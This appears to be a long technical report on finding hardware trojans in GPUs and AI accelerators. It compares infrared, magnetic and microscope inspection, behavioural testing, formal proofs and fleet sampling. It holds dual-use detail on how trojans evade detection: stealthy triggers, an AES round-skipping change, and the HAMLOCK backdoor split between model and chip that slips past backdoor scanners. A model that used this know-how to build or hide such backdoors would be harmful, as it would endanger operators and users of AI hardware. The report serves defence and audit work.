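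The images came from an expensive laser microscope at Fail Sec Labs. Huang says a home-made setup shows many of the same details less clearly, and that even a basic one would reveal an extra block. But GPU operators don't have the source code they would need to know how many blocks there should be. Comparing two GPUs would reveal an extra block only if one of them lacked it.

### Changes that infrared misses

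Huang's talk describes attacks that are progressively harder to see. The easiest to see is a network chip with an added processor and a few kilobytes of memory, which records traffic and sends it out when the chip receives a secret message. He estimates that this attack would cost less than $300,000 up front. Anyone with an infrared picture of a genuine chip could spot the change.

A subtler attack adds 10 to 100 logic cells to a processor so that a rare instruction bypasses memory protection. Huang rates this as "probably detectable", because adding cells usually shifts the ones around them. A patient attacker could keep everything else in place, and the image might then look normal.

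His hardest example adds no cells at all. The encryption standard AES-256 scrambles data in 14 rounds, and a chip can save space by passing the data through the same circuit 14 times. The attacker changes a few connections so that only two of the rounds affect the result. The chip still takes the usual time and uses about the usual power. It also decrypts its own messages correctly, because decryption has the same fault. But two rounds of AES are weak, so an outsider who intercepts the messages may be able to read them. The change might involve only the vias between two layers of metal, which the camera can't see. (A test with a known key would expose it immediately, but some chips never let anyone choose or read the key.)

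Infrared imaging also misses changes made only to the dopants, and the single-capacitor trojan built at the University of Michigan would be far too small for it to detect. Huang proposes combining the images with a scan chain, a test circuit that most chips already contain. It links the chip's flip-flops into a long line so that a tester can load a pattern, let the logic run briefly and read out the result. This checks the connections between gates, which the camera can't do.

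A malicious chip could recognise the test and give the right answers until the test ended. But it would need extra circuitry to compute both the honest and dishonest answers, and a demanding enough test would make that circuitry large enough to see. Huang thinks this approach is practical at 22 nm. On the most advanced chips, he expects the test would have to force an attacker to add hundreds of gates. He has not yet proved how much extra logic a given test would force an attacker to add, and GPU vendors keep their test patterns secret, so for now this is a plan for small security chips whose designers cooperate.

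### Power, radio and magnetic fingerprints

A chip's electrical behaviour can also reveal added circuitry. Every transistor draws a little current when it switches, and a trojan's trigger must continuously monitor for its activation signal, so it uses some power even while the payload is inactive. An inspector can run the same program on several chips and compare their power use, the radio waves they emit or the magnetic fields above them.

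The main obstacle is process variation. No factory makes two identical chips, and slight differences in the transistors change how much power each chip uses. If an inspector averages n measurements of each chip, the spread of the results is

√(σ_chip² + σ_noise² / n)

where σ_chip is the normal variation between chips and σ_noise is the measurement error. More measurements reduce the second term but not the first. Suppose that genuine 1,000 W GPUs vary by 1 percent, or 10 W. A trojan that uses a milliwatt would change the total by a ten-thousandth of that, and no amount of patience would reveal it.

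Measuring a small area at a time makes a trojan easier to detect, because the trojan then accounts for a larger share of the current. An ordinary magnetic probe measures one point at a time, at a resolution of about 60 micrometres. The quantum diamond microscope that Ashok and colleagues used images an area 3.7 mm square at once, at a resolution of 5 to 10 micrometres.

The sensor is a thin diamond placed on the chip. It has defects near its surface, each a nitrogen atom beside a gap in the crystal. The defects glow red under a green laser and dim slightly when microwaves of the right frequency hit them. That frequency depends on the magnetic field, so the researchers can map the field, and hence the currents below, by sweeping through the frequencies and filming the glow. One map takes one to five minutes.

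The researchers tested this on an FPGA, a chip whose logic circuits a user can reconfigure. They loaded a clean circuit, then the same circuit with a trojan added around it, and measured each version 80 times. A neural network reduced each image to four numbers, and another program grouped the results without labels showing which circuit each came from.

The software correctly classified 87.2 percent of the measurements for the larger of the simple triggers that the team designed. With the smallest triggers included, it classified 76.9 percent correctly and missed 36.8 percent of the measurements with a trojan. It also found all five trojans from a standard collection hidden in encryption circuits. The smallest trigger it detected used 0.5 percent as many logic elements as the encryption circuit. That trigger was outside the diamond's field of view, but the microscope picked up changes in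 the wiring that supplied it. On a simpler measure of difference, this trojan scored only 1.04, compared with 1 for the clean circuit.

Every measurement came from a single chip, which is the more serious limitation. The clean and altered circuits shared the same transistors, so there was no process variation between them. The results are good evidence that the microscope can detect small differences in current, but not that it can tell a trojan from an ordinary difference between two chips. Ashok and colleagues say they still need to test several chips. They also opened the package to bring the diamond close to the silicon.

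Half a percent of a Rubin GPU would be about 1.7 billion transistors, whereas a trojan might need only a thousand. An inspector could scan the die in sections, about 60 of them for an H100, so that a trojan would make up a larger share of the circuitry in each scan. But a GPU's main power wiring faces down into the package, so the diamond would have to lie on the far side of the silicon, where the magnetic image is blurrier. The diamond would also sit where the heat sink normally goes, and the inspector would still have to cool the GPU.

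The study's best idea may be its method for working without a golden reference. An inspector measures many chips, uses software to sort them into groups, then destroys one from each group and compares it with the layout file. If that chip is clean, the inspector treats the rest of its group as clean too. The laboratory's findings would then be evidence about the chips in use, which destructive inspection alone does not provide. The method works only if the groups reflect differences in design rather than ordinary variation, and the inspector still needs the layout file.

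### Tamper protection that blocks inspection

Attackers can also use infrared light to see through the back of a chip and watch transistors switch as they handle a secret, or to cause errors with a laser. In September 2026, AMD acknowledged such an attack on its older FPGAs in *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)*. A researcher had recovered part of the encrypted data that sets up the chip. AMD said this was outside the chips' threat model and advised customers at high risk to consider protective enclosures or coatings that make the back of the chip hard to reach.

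In November AMD announced its Versal TR chips, which have the protection built in. They combine processors with reconfigurable logic, and a second die containing sensors is bonded over the entire back of the main one. If somebody tampers with the sensor die or removes it, the chip will not start, according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. AMD is aiming the chips at defence, finance, industrial systems and data-centre networking.

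The added die covers the surface that IRIS needs, so a buyer who chooses a Versal TR to keep spies out gives up the best low-cost way to inspect the chip. The buyer also has another active die to trust. Some other protections also conflict with inspection. Flashbots' *ZTEE* describes chips that derive keys from their own microscopic irregularities and can be designed so that cutting into the silicon changes the key. Thinning such a chip for an X-ray scan would presumably destroy the key that identifies it.

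Each Versal TR part has an ordinary counterpart with the same logic and no protective die. Inspectors could examine the counterpart, which might reveal an unexpected block in the shared design, but again it would not be the chip in use. AMD could also photograph every main die before covering it and give the photograph to the customer, who would have to trust it.

The better protection depends on where the attacker is. A machine in an unguarded building needs the shield, because someone could open it at any time. An operator who has a locked data hall but worries about an attacker at the factory would do better with a bare, polished chip. The choice is not urgent, because AMD plans to ship samples in the second half of 2027 and has not announced the shield for its server processors. AMD also warns that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof".

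### The methods compared

The GPU times are estimates for the H100's 814 mm² die, based on published speeds. "Reference" means what an inspector needs in order to recognise a malicious change.

| Method | Finest detail | Does the unit survive? | Reference | Feasible for a large GPU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, layer by layer | A few nanometres | No | Layout file, or a second unit | Possibly, at great expense; at best about 27 hours per layer, plus preparation |
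| Ptychography of a cut-out sample | 4 nm | No | Layout file, or a second unit | Only for a fragment under 5 micrometres wide |
| Ptychographic laminography | 18.9 nm | Uncertain, because the silicon must be thinned to 20 micrometres | Layout file, or a second unit | No; about 3,500 years at the speed of the 2019 scan |
| NIST's laboratory X-ray machine | 75–80 nm | No | Layout file, or a second unit | No; about 500 years, and too coarse |
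| Infrared (IRIS) | About 1 micrometre | Yes | Design data, or an image of a clean unit | Yes for large added blocks, in an hour or two, if the back is bare |
| Total power use | None | Yes | Clean units, or many units to sort into groups | Easy to measure, but small trojans disappear in normal variation |
| Magnetic or radio probe | About 60 micrometres | Yes | Clean units, or many units to sort into groups | Possible, with the same problem |
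| Quantum diamond microscope | 5–10 micrometres | Usually, but the 2022 test required opening the package | Many units, with one from each group destroyed and compared with the layout | Not shown; cooling and process variation are unsolved |

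## Testing what a chip does

Testers can also leave a chip intact, run it, and check whether it does anything it shouldn't. These behavioural tests don't require a layout file, and they can in principle expose a hidden function in the original design, which comparing a chip with its layout cannot do. But a well-hidden function does nothing until something triggers it, and the testers don't know the trigger.

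### Factory tests

Every chip goes through electrical tests before it ships. A machine loads patterns of ones and zeros into the chip, lets the logic run, and compares the outputs with those the design should give. Engineers choose the patterns to expose particular defects, such as a wire stuck at 0 or a transistor that switches too slowly.

Running test patterns through a chip should catch many crude changes, such as a swapped cell that always inverts its output, but it is less effective at finding added circuits. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) points out that engineers generate the patterns from a design without a trojan. Patterns that exercise every gate in that design may never activate an added gate.

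Many chips also test themselves when they start. One circuit generates pseudo-random patterns, and another compresses the outputs into a signature, typically 32 bits, which the chip compares with a stored value. A faulty chip has about a 1 in 2³² chance of producing the right signature. That chance is negligible for an accidental defect, but a saboteur who knows the patterns can simulate different changes until one gives the right signature. Dubrova and colleagues estimate that this takes about 2.1 billion (2³¹) simulations on average. The sabotaged random-number generator that Becker and colleagues designed but did not build could pass its self-test this way.

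Dubrova and colleagues propose programming a secret starting value for the test patterns into the chip after it leaves the factory, so that the saboteur can't know which signature to match. A remote server could instead choose new patterns for each test. Either method would make the signature much harder to rig, but a trojan that waits for a trigger would presumably still pass. A dishonest foundry could also alter the self-test circuit so that it always reports success.

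### Random and directed inputs

GPU vendors keep their factory test patterns secret, so an operator has to test with ordinary programs and network traffic. In random testing, software feeds the chip a huge number of random inputs while testers look for crashes, wrong answers or unexpected traffic. This takes little effort and can find careless mistakes and functions that a short input can trigger.

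In a directed test, the tester checks for a suspected problem, for example by trying to read another customer's memory on a shared GPU or by sending malformed packets to a network card. Islam and colleagues write that companies do this through penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the system, and that the results depend heavily on the specialists' skill, particularly with new kinds of attack.

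Islam and colleagues note that tests on finished silicon run at full speed but reveal little of what happens inside the chip. A simulation of the design runs far more slowly, but it lets engineers watch every wire, and the test software can favour inputs that reach new parts of the circuit. An operator without the design can't simulate it and can test only the finished chip.

### Searching for undocumented commands

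Testers can also work through a chip's possible instructions and note any that it accepts but the manual doesn't list. If instructions are 32 bits long, there are about 4.3 billion of them, and trying them all at a million a second takes about 72 minutes.

Instructions on NVIDIA's recent GPUs are 128 bits long, so nobody can try every one. Testers can instead vary the bits that seem to select the operation and hold the rest constant. They can also search for undocumented registers by reading and writing addresses that no manual mentions. This can crash the machine, so it is preferable to use one that isn't needed for other work.

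This kind of search works on functions that nobody tried hard to hide. Philippe Teuwen found the shared key in Fudan's door cards by trying commands outside the card standard. But a chip can ignore a secret command unless a password comes first, so a tester without the password can't tell it from an invalid one. (The registers used in Operation Triangulation took a check value with each write.) Most of what a search finds will be legitimate, since vendors leave many test and repair features undocumented.

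### Running the same computation on another maker's chip

If a GPU gives wrong answers under certain conditions, testers can expose this by running the same computation on another company's chip and comparing the results, without knowing the right answer in advance. This can catch only wrong answers that occur during a comparison, so an operator may want to routinely check some of its real work this way.

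Genuine chips also give slightly different results from one another. Multiplying large matrices involves adding long lists of numbers, and different GPUs add them in different orders, which changes the rounding. The usual 32-bit number format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it can represent only even numbers. Starting with 16,777,216 and adding 1 twice gives 16,777,216, because each sum rounds back down, while adding the two 1s first gives 16,777,218.

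When two chips run the same language model, a tiny numerical difference can change which of two almost equally likely words comes next, and the two answers then diverge. Testers can avoid this by giving both chips the same text at every step and comparing the scores they compute for possible next words, with some tolerance for rounding. But a hidden function could make changes smaller than the tolerance. If the last bit of each number is allowed to vary, a million numbers could carry 125 kilobytes of stolen data.

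A stricter test works only for the multiplication circuits. It uses whole-number inputs small enough that no running total exceeds 2²⁴, so the order of addition makes no difference. Two chips that keep 24 binary digits in their running totals should then agree exactly, and any mismatch needs an explanation.

Chips from different makers are also not fully independent. TSMC makes data-centre GPUs for both AMD and NVIDIA, and two designs can share memory suppliers or licensed circuit blocks. Comparing chips' outputs would not detect a GPU that copies a model's weights to a network card while giving correct answers.

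### How long it takes to find a trigger by chance

Suppose a hidden function runs only when the chip receives one particular n-bit value. A random input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching it, so testers need 2ⁿ tries on average. For a three-byte trigger, n is 24 and the chance is about six in a hundred million. A GPU making a billion tries a second would find it in about a sixtieth of a second.

Each extra trigger bit doubles the work. *TrojanWhisper* cites trojans from the research literature with an activation probability of about 6.4 × 10⁻²³, which falls between those of the 64-bit and 128-bit triggers in the table.

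| Trigger | Chance per random try | Average time on one GPU | Average time on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 bits (three bytes) | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.017 seconds | Under a microsecond |
| 64 bits | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | About 580 years | About 2 days |
| Example in *TrojanWhisper* (2024) | 6.4 × 10⁻²³ | About 490,000 years | About 5 years |
| 128 bits | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹ | About 10²² years | About 10¹⁷ years |

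These times assume a billion tries a second per GPU, which is optimistic. If the trigger has to arrive in a network packet or at the start of a program, each try takes much longer. The testers also have to send the value to the right part of the chip and notice when the hidden function runs. If the function only copies a key into spare memory, they could trigger it without noticing and pass the chip.

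A 128-bit trigger is still easy for an attacker to use, because it is only 16 bytes long and the attacker knows the value. The chip has to store that value and compare it with incoming data, which takes perhaps a few hundred gates, a tiny fraction of those on a GPU.

### Triggers that depend on order or time

A trigger can also consist of several values in a particular order. Two specific 64-bit values in succession are as unlikely to come up at random as one specific 128-bit value, although each could look like ordinary data. The circuit only has to store how much of the sequence it has received.

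Other triggers wait for a certain amount of time. A 56-bit counter that advances a billion times a second takes about 2.3 years to run out, and testers can't make it go faster by trying more inputs. They might be able to set the counter directly through the chip's test circuits, but only if the attacker connected it to them. (An ordinary counter loses its place when the power goes off, so regular restarts would keep resetting it unless it saves its progress somewhere.)

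### A2's capacitor

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) is the best evidence that a trojan in a real, manufactured processor can get past ordinary tests. Its trojan uses a capacitor instead of comparing values or counting.

The circuit has a small capacitor and a larger one. Each time a chosen wire switches, the small capacitor shares its charge with the large one, whose voltage rises by

ΔV = C_small × (V_supply − V) / (C_small + C_large)

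where V is the large capacitor's voltage before the step. Charge also leaks away all the time. If the wire switches only occasionally, the leak wins and the voltage stays low. If it switches rapidly, the voltage passes a threshold after roughly 7 to 14 switches and the trojan activates.

The researchers chose the wire that signals a division by zero because ordinary programs rarely use it but an attacker can control it. The attacking program divides by zero 500 times in a loop, then checks whether it has gained full privileges. A second version combines two complete trigger circuits and needs a program that alternates between two kinds of division, which ordinary software is even less likely to do.

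Both versions worked in all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. Five ordinary benchmark programs, run at the same temperatures, never triggered either one. Five programs are not many, and a tester who happened to divide by zero repeatedly could have activated the simpler version. But Yang and colleagues point out that most harmless software runs the same with or without extra privileges, so the tester might not have noticed.

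The capacitor-based analogue trigger can also take up as few as one cell, whereas a digital circuit that did the same job took 91. The analogue trigger used at most half a microwatt, while the processor used 16 to 24 milliwatts running the benchmarks.

Yang and colleagues expect a similar trojan to be harder to detect in a large server processor, because more circuitry surrounds it. It might also be harder to use, because large processors have several copies of the same circuit and the attacker can't be sure which copy will do the division. A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units, which would presumably make the trojan even harder to use there.

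### A backdoor split between a model and a chip

Some trojans target the AI model that the chip runs. In an ordinary model backdoor, the attacker changes the weights so that the model gives a wrong answer whenever its input contains a certain pattern, such as a small coloured square in a photograph. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the chip produces the wrong answer instead of the model.

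The simplest version changes one neuron, a unit that multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up:

a = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the image, w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that never decreases as its input grows. The attacker sets the weights to zero outside a patch 3 pixels square. They choose the weights inside it, or the pattern itself, to make the result as large as possible when the pattern is present, and adjust b so that the result for ordinary images stays below a threshold. This neuron has little effect on the rest of the model, which still classifies the image correctly.

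On the chip, one small circuit monitors the neuron's output. In the simplest case it reads only the sign bit, which shows whether the output is positive. When the pattern appears, a second circuit adds a large amount to the score for the attacker's chosen answer, making it the highest score. Another version uses three neurons in different layers and activates only when all three outputs are unusually high.

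The researchers tested this on four standard image sets, including handwritten digits, traffic signs and ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They used chip-design software to estimate the circuits' size and power for a 45 nm process.

| | One neuron | Three neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success with the altered hardware | 100% | 93–100% |
| Attack success with the model alone | 0.6% at most | 0.6% at most |
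| Accuracy lost on normal images | Up to 2.6 percentage points | Up to 2.8 percentage points |
| Added chip area | 71 µm², at most 0.08% | 100 µm², at most 0.10% |
| Added power | At most 1.14% | At most 3.39% |

The highest power figures come from one very compact accelerator. On the other two designs, the circuits added no more than 0.05 percent.

Tests of the model alone miss the attack because the model behaves correctly on its own. Neural Cleanse, a standard tool for finding backdoors, searches for a small pattern that makes a model change its answer, but no such pattern exists here. A second tool looks for models that behave like known backdoored ones. Neither tool flagged an altered model in any trial. The one-neuron version of the attack still worked every time after further training, a common way to remove backdoors. The training software treated the attacker's images as ordinary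 examples because the model already classified them correctly.

The researchers tried two methods that test the model and the hardware together, looking only at inputs and outputs. Both did little or no better than guessing, even though testing the combination should be better, since it does give wrong answers. Comparing the answers with those from a clean chip would expose the attack immediately, but only if one of the test images contained the pattern.

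Amgain and colleagues call the hardware part undetectable, which goes further than their evidence. They argued that electrical tests and power measurements would fail, but did not run any. Puschner and colleagues found every added cell in their test, so a laboratory with the layout file would have a good chance of finding the circuits if a foundry had added them. It would be unlikely to find circuits that were already in the layout.

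### Whether HAMLOCK would work on a data-centre GPU

The attack targets small custom accelerators for devices such as cars and cameras, and Amgain and colleagues explicitly exclude GPUs. On a chip built for one model, each neuron has a fixed place in the circuit, so the attacker knows which wire to watch. A GPU divides its work among thousands of arithmetic units in a way that can change with the software version or the number of requests.

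For accelerators that run many models, the researchers assume that the attacker also controls the software that assigns work to the chip, and so can send the chosen neurons to the altered units. NVIDIA could do this on its own GPUs, but a saboteur at the foundry would need an accomplice working on the software or a circuit that recognises the signal wherever it appears.

The attacker also has to change the model. In the paper, the victim gives the model to the hardware manufacturer, who changes it. An AI company that trains its own model and loads it onto its own servers doesn't normally give the manufacturer the model, although a company that downloads a public model could receive an altered one. Large models also often use 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, so a circuit that reads the 32-bit format would need changes.

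The 71 µm² circuit would fit easily on a GPU. Even at 45 nm, it would take up less than a ten-millionth of an H100's die. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of the paper's authors, expects the trigger to work with language models on custom accelerators, and the team is now developing such attacks. Nobody has publicly shown that the trigger works on a GPU. HAMLOCK is still a reason for operators to run safety tests on the hardware that will serve the model, because a good result on other hardware is weak evidence against a backdoor that needs a particular chip.

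### Reading the design source

If the vendor lets an auditor read the hardware description, the auditor can look for the trigger in the code instead of guessing it. A comparison with an unexplained 128-bit constant, for example, is easy to question once found. The auditor can also simulate the circuit and try to prove properties of it.

*VeriChat* (2026) shows how these checks work together. It describes an AI assistant for engineers who look for security problems in chip designs, which can run several open-source design tools. In the main demonstration, a user uploads a small encryption-circuit block that contains a trojan. When the block receives the bytes DE, AD and BE in that order (the three-byte trigger from the table), it leaks the secret key one bit at a time through a status light.

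Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *VeriChat*, ran four checks:

1. A syntax check found no errors, as one would expect, since a trojan can be perfectly valid code.
2. Software converted the code into a circuit and listed its parts. The assistant noticed seven one-bit storage elements that this kind of block shouldn't need.
3. The assistant wrote a simulation with random inputs, then a near miss, then the exact trigger. The block worked normally until the trigger arrived, then leaked the key.
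4. The assistant wrote a rule that the light must stay off after the trigger sequence, and a formal tool found a case that broke it.

The formal check took three attempts because the assistant's first two sets of rules were too broad. The tool reported the failure at its first step, before three bytes could have arrived, so the check presumably started with the trojan already armed. Normally an engineer would need to confirm that the circuit can reach that state by itself, but the simulation had already shown that it can.

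This example demonstrates the workflow well, but it is a very easy test of detection. The circuit is tiny, the researchers knew about the trojan, and its parts have names such as "trojan_armed" and "trig_cnt", where a real attacker would choose less revealing ones. VeriChat's headline score of 87.73 percent is the share of factual claims in its answers to 40 questions that an expert judged correct, so it doesn't measure how many trojans the assistant finds.

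### AI tools that look for trojans

PEARL, an AI tool from the University of Missouri, prompts a general language model to judge whether chip code contains a trojan and explain why, sometimes after showing it a few worked examples. It doesn't need a clean copy of the design for comparison. According to TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate*, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 97 percent accuracy and DeepSeek-V2 about 91 percent. The test designs came from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with planted trojans, and from two older sets of standard test circuits.

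*TrojanLoC* (2025) uses language models adapted to chip code to check whole blocks for trojans, and also tries to find the malicious lines. It draws on more than 17,000 designs with four main families of trojan. It ranks lines by how suspicious they are, and the real trojan lines usually come in the top few percent, which cuts the amount of code a person has to read by more than a factor of ten. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) reports that TrojanLoC's F1 score, which penalises both missed trojans and false alarms, is 99 percent for whole blocks.

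Scores like these would be useful in a real audit. Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks, one of which contains a trojan, and a tool is right 97 percent of the time on both clean and infected blocks. It would wrongly flag about 30 clean blocks and would probably flag the infected one too, so an auditor would have about 31 blocks to read carefully instead of 1,000.

But the researchers tested these tools on trojans planted for research, often in public collections that may have been in the language models' training data. A high score shows that a tool can recognise trojans like those in the test. An attacker can download the same tools and revise a trojan until none of them flags it. The 2026 survey describes an AI system, NetDeTox, that rewrote circuits without changing what they do and evaded detectors in 90 percent of cases. Those detectors were looking for stolen designs, but the same approach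 could presumably work against trojan detectors.

*TrojanWhisper* partly addresses this by rewriting the test code without changing its function, then checking whether a model still finds the trojan. A better test would have one team invent new trojans and hide them in large commercial designs, while another team searched for them without knowing how many there were. Current models are several generations ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo and should be better at reading code, but attackers can use them too.

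A GPU would also be harder to check than most of these test circuits because its parts come from several companies. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* finds that current language-model tools don't properly account for the connections between parts of a system or the boundaries between different vendors' parts. A trojan split between two harmless-looking blocks could go undetected by a tool that reads one block at a time.

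### Why testing can't rule out a hidden function

The case against relying on tests has five steps:

1. What a chip does depends on its inputs and on everything it has stored.
2. Nobody can try all the combinations. Just 300 stored bits can have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ different values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a GPU stores many billions of bits.
3. Someone who adds a hidden function can choose a trigger that testers are extremely unlikely to try.
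4. Until the trigger arrives, the chip can give the same outputs as a clean one.
5. A clean chip and a malicious one can therefore pass exactly the same tests, and the results can't show which of them the tester has.

The third step is the easiest to dispute, because it assumes that somebody hid the function carefully. An engineer who forgets to remove a test mode has no reason to protect it with a 128-bit secret, so a search may well find it. Attackers also need a trigger they can deliver to the chip later, and the circuit that recognises it has to fit on the chip.

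The fourth step applies only to the chip's outputs. A waiting trigger still takes up space and usually draws some power, so a microscope or a sensitive enough measurement could reveal it. Even so, testing outputs can't prove that a chip has no hidden function. Passing many tests makes an accidental or poorly hidden function less likely, but it barely changes the likelihood of one with a long, well-chosen trigger.

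### What a formal proof can exclude

Someone with the design source can use a formal proof, which doesn't require trying inputs one at a time. An engineer writes a rule in mathematical form, such as "a program without privileges never reads protected memory", and software tries to prove that the rule holds for every possible input and every state the circuit can reach. If it succeeds, no trigger of any length can make the design break that rule, even one that random testing would take 10¹⁷ years to find.

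VeriChat used bounded model checking, which covers only a fixed number of steps from the start. A check of the first 1,000 steps would miss a trojan whose counter takes 2⁵⁶ steps to trigger it. To exclude such a trojan, the engineer needs an unbounded proof, which covers any number of steps. The engineer can do this, for example, by showing that the rule holds at the start and that no single step can break it.

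Islam and colleagues write that formal methods and other checks on the design source don't scale well to large designs and generally can't consider several kinds of attack in combination. Proving that a whole GPU follows useful rules is probably out of reach for now, although better AI tools could change that. A vendor could start with the blocks that matter most, such as those that separate customers' memory or hold secret keys, but it would also have to show that no other block can bypass them.

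### The proof covers the design, not the chip

A2 shows what can go wrong after a successful proof. Yang and colleagues assumed that the design was correct up to the layout file, then added their capacitor. A proof that ordinary programs can't gain full privileges would have held for the design but not for the finished chip. The hardware description treats signals as ones and zeros, so it can't represent charge slowly building up in the added capacitor.

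Engineers can extend the proof as far as the layout, using other software to check that the network of gates does the same thing as the original description and that the layout contains the same gates and connections. Somebody then has to compare the physical chip with the layout under a microscope, which is expensive and can miss things. A proof and a physical inspection are much stronger together, because the proof covers what the design does and the inspection covers whether the foundry built that design.

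### Functions written into the specification

Proofs also depend on someone choosing the right specification. Suppose a GPU's internal specification includes a maintenance command that copies the contents of memory to a network port. Engineers could give a valid proof that the design matches the specification, but anyone who knows the command could still use it to copy a customer's data.

A different rule, such as "no command sends one customer's data to anyone else", would make the proof fail and expose the problem. But the vendor normally writes both the specification and the rules. A vendor that wanted the command could leave out that rule or add an exception for maintenance. An honest vendor could also omit the rule because nobody thought of it.

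Customers should therefore help choose the rules, or have an independent auditor do it. The auditor should also compare the internal specification with the manual that customers receive, which takes no mathematics. Any command that appears only in the internal specification is a hidden function.

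## How many units to inspect and what a clean result shows

The most thorough hardware inspections destroy the unit, so an operator with 100,000 GPUs can inspect only a sample this way. If someone has altered 1,000 of the GPUs, a random sample of about 300 will probably include at least one of them. If only one GPU has been altered, the operator would have to inspect 95,000 to be equally confident of finding it.

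### The sampling formula

Suppose a fleet has N units and someone has altered k of them. The operator inspects n units chosen at random, and inspecting an altered unit detects the alteration with probability d. According to the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), plant inspectors, who also judge whole shipments from samples, call d the "efficacy of detection".

Any given unit has an n/N chance of being in the sample. The operator finds an altered unit only if it is in the sample and the inspection works, which has a probability of d·n/N. The chance of missing that unit is therefore 1 − d·n/N, and the chance of missing all k of them is roughly that number multiplied by itself k times. So:

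P(at least one find) ≈ 1 − (1 − d·n/N)^k

This is approximate because the units aren't quite independent. If one altered unit is left out of the sample, each of the others is slightly more likely to be in it, so the true chance of finding at least one is a little higher. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a similar approximation to decide how many items of nuclear material to check. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that an exact calculation would reduce the sample by at most three items.

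To find the sample size for a desired probability P, rearrange the formula:

n ≈ (N/d) · (1 − (1 − P)^(1/k))

The formula assumes that the attacker can't predict or influence which units the operator picks, and that someone investigates every alarm well enough to tell a real alteration from a speck of dust. It also assumes that the inspection's misses are independent, meaning that missing one altered GPU doesn't make it more likely to miss the next. This last assumption is often false, because an inspection that can't detect an alteration in one GPU probably can't detect the same alteration in a thousand others.

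### What a sample costs

Morgan Stanley estimates that NVIDIA will charge the largest cloud companies $55,000 for each Rubin GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. The table uses that price, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, a 95 percent chance of a find and perfect detection (d = 1).

| Altered GPUs | GPUs to inspect | Price of the destroyed GPUs |
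|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 300 | $16.5 million |
| 100 | About 2,950 | $162 million |
| 10 | About 25,900 | $1.4 billion |
| 1 | 95,000 | $5.2 billion |

In the last row, the operator would have 5,000 GPUs left, and a 5 percent chance that the altered one was still among them.

Smaller buyers probably pay more. A server with eight of the older B300 GPUs cost about $550,000 in the United States in April 2026, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China*. That is about $69,000 per GPU, including its share of the rest of the server.

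Laboratory time may be harder to get than money. At the fastest published microscope speed, photographing one layer of an H100 would take 27 hours, so photographing one layer of 300 such chips would keep one microscope running nonstop for 11 months.

When the sample is a small part of the fleet, a 95 percent chance of at least one find requires an expected number of finds, d·k·n/N, of about three. The sample size therefore depends mostly on the share of altered units. An operator with a million GPUs, 1 percent of them altered, also needs a sample of about 300. A small operator needs nearly as many. With 1,000 GPUs, ten of them altered, it would have to destroy about 259, or a quarter of its fleet.

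Inspectors need a larger sample if an inspection can miss an altered unit. In the 2023 microscope test, inspectors found only half of the replaced cells on the most modern chip. If d, the chance that inspecting an altered unit reveals the alteration, is also one half, the sample in the table's first row doubles to about 600. If only one GPU in the fleet is altered, inspectors would find it only half the time even if they checked every GPU.

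The operator also has to pick each GPU separately, which means opening nearly 300 servers. Taking all eight GPUs from each of 38 servers would be easier, but altered GPUs may have arrived together. If all 1,000 altered GPUs were in 125 servers, a sample of 38 servers would have only about a 32 percent chance of including at least one of those servers.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies that want to withstand attacks by the most capable states, asks organisations to assess a sample of AI accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that memory isolation, attestation and firmware checks work as specified. The draft doesn't set a sample size. If 1,000 GPUs in a delivery of 100,000 had been altered, a company that picked ten at random would have about a 10 percent chance of including an altered one.

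### A change to every chip or to a few

A saboteur who alters a mask changes every chip the foundry makes with it, so inspecting one chip is enough if the inspection can detect the change. The exact chance of a find from one chip is d. The first formula gives only 63 percent here because it underestimates the chance when k is a large part of N. An operator worried about this attack can get good evidence for the price of one or two GPUs and the laboratory work.

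The attacker can avoid this by altering fewer chips. *TPAD* (2015) considers design software that secretly adds a trojan. The trojan would normally be in every chip, so destroying a few would reveal it, but a software supplier with close ties to the foundry might arrange for only a limited number of chips to be altered. *TPAD* calculates that with 50 altered chips in a batch of 100,000, inspectors would have to destroy 8 percent of the batch to have a 99 percent chance of finding one. This report's formula gives nearly 9 percent. With five altered chips in a batch of 10,000, *TPAD* gives 58 percent and the formula gives 60 percent.

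*TPAD* concludes that operators should use checks that leave the chip intact to find attacks that alter few units. Such a check can be useful even if it misses most alterations, because the operator can apply it to every unit. If an infrared scan had a 10 percent chance of spotting a given altered GPU, scanning the whole fleet would find at least one of 30 altered GPUs about 96 percent of the time. Destroying 300 GPUs to examine them with a microscope that never missed an alteration would find at least one about 9 percent of the time. But scanning more GPUs won't help if the alteration is too small for infrared light to reveal.

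In the extreme case, an attacker alters equipment for only one customer. *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) quotes an NSA document about implanted devices that the agency knew were going to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, for its part of the internet's backbone. Other buyers could have taken apart any number of devices of the same model without finding an implant.

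### Keeping the sample random

An attacker who knows which units the operator will inspect can leave those units clean. The operator's easiest mistake is to let the vendor send a sample for testing. Testing a few GPUs bought from a shop is hardly better if the attacker intercepts deliveries to a particular data centre.

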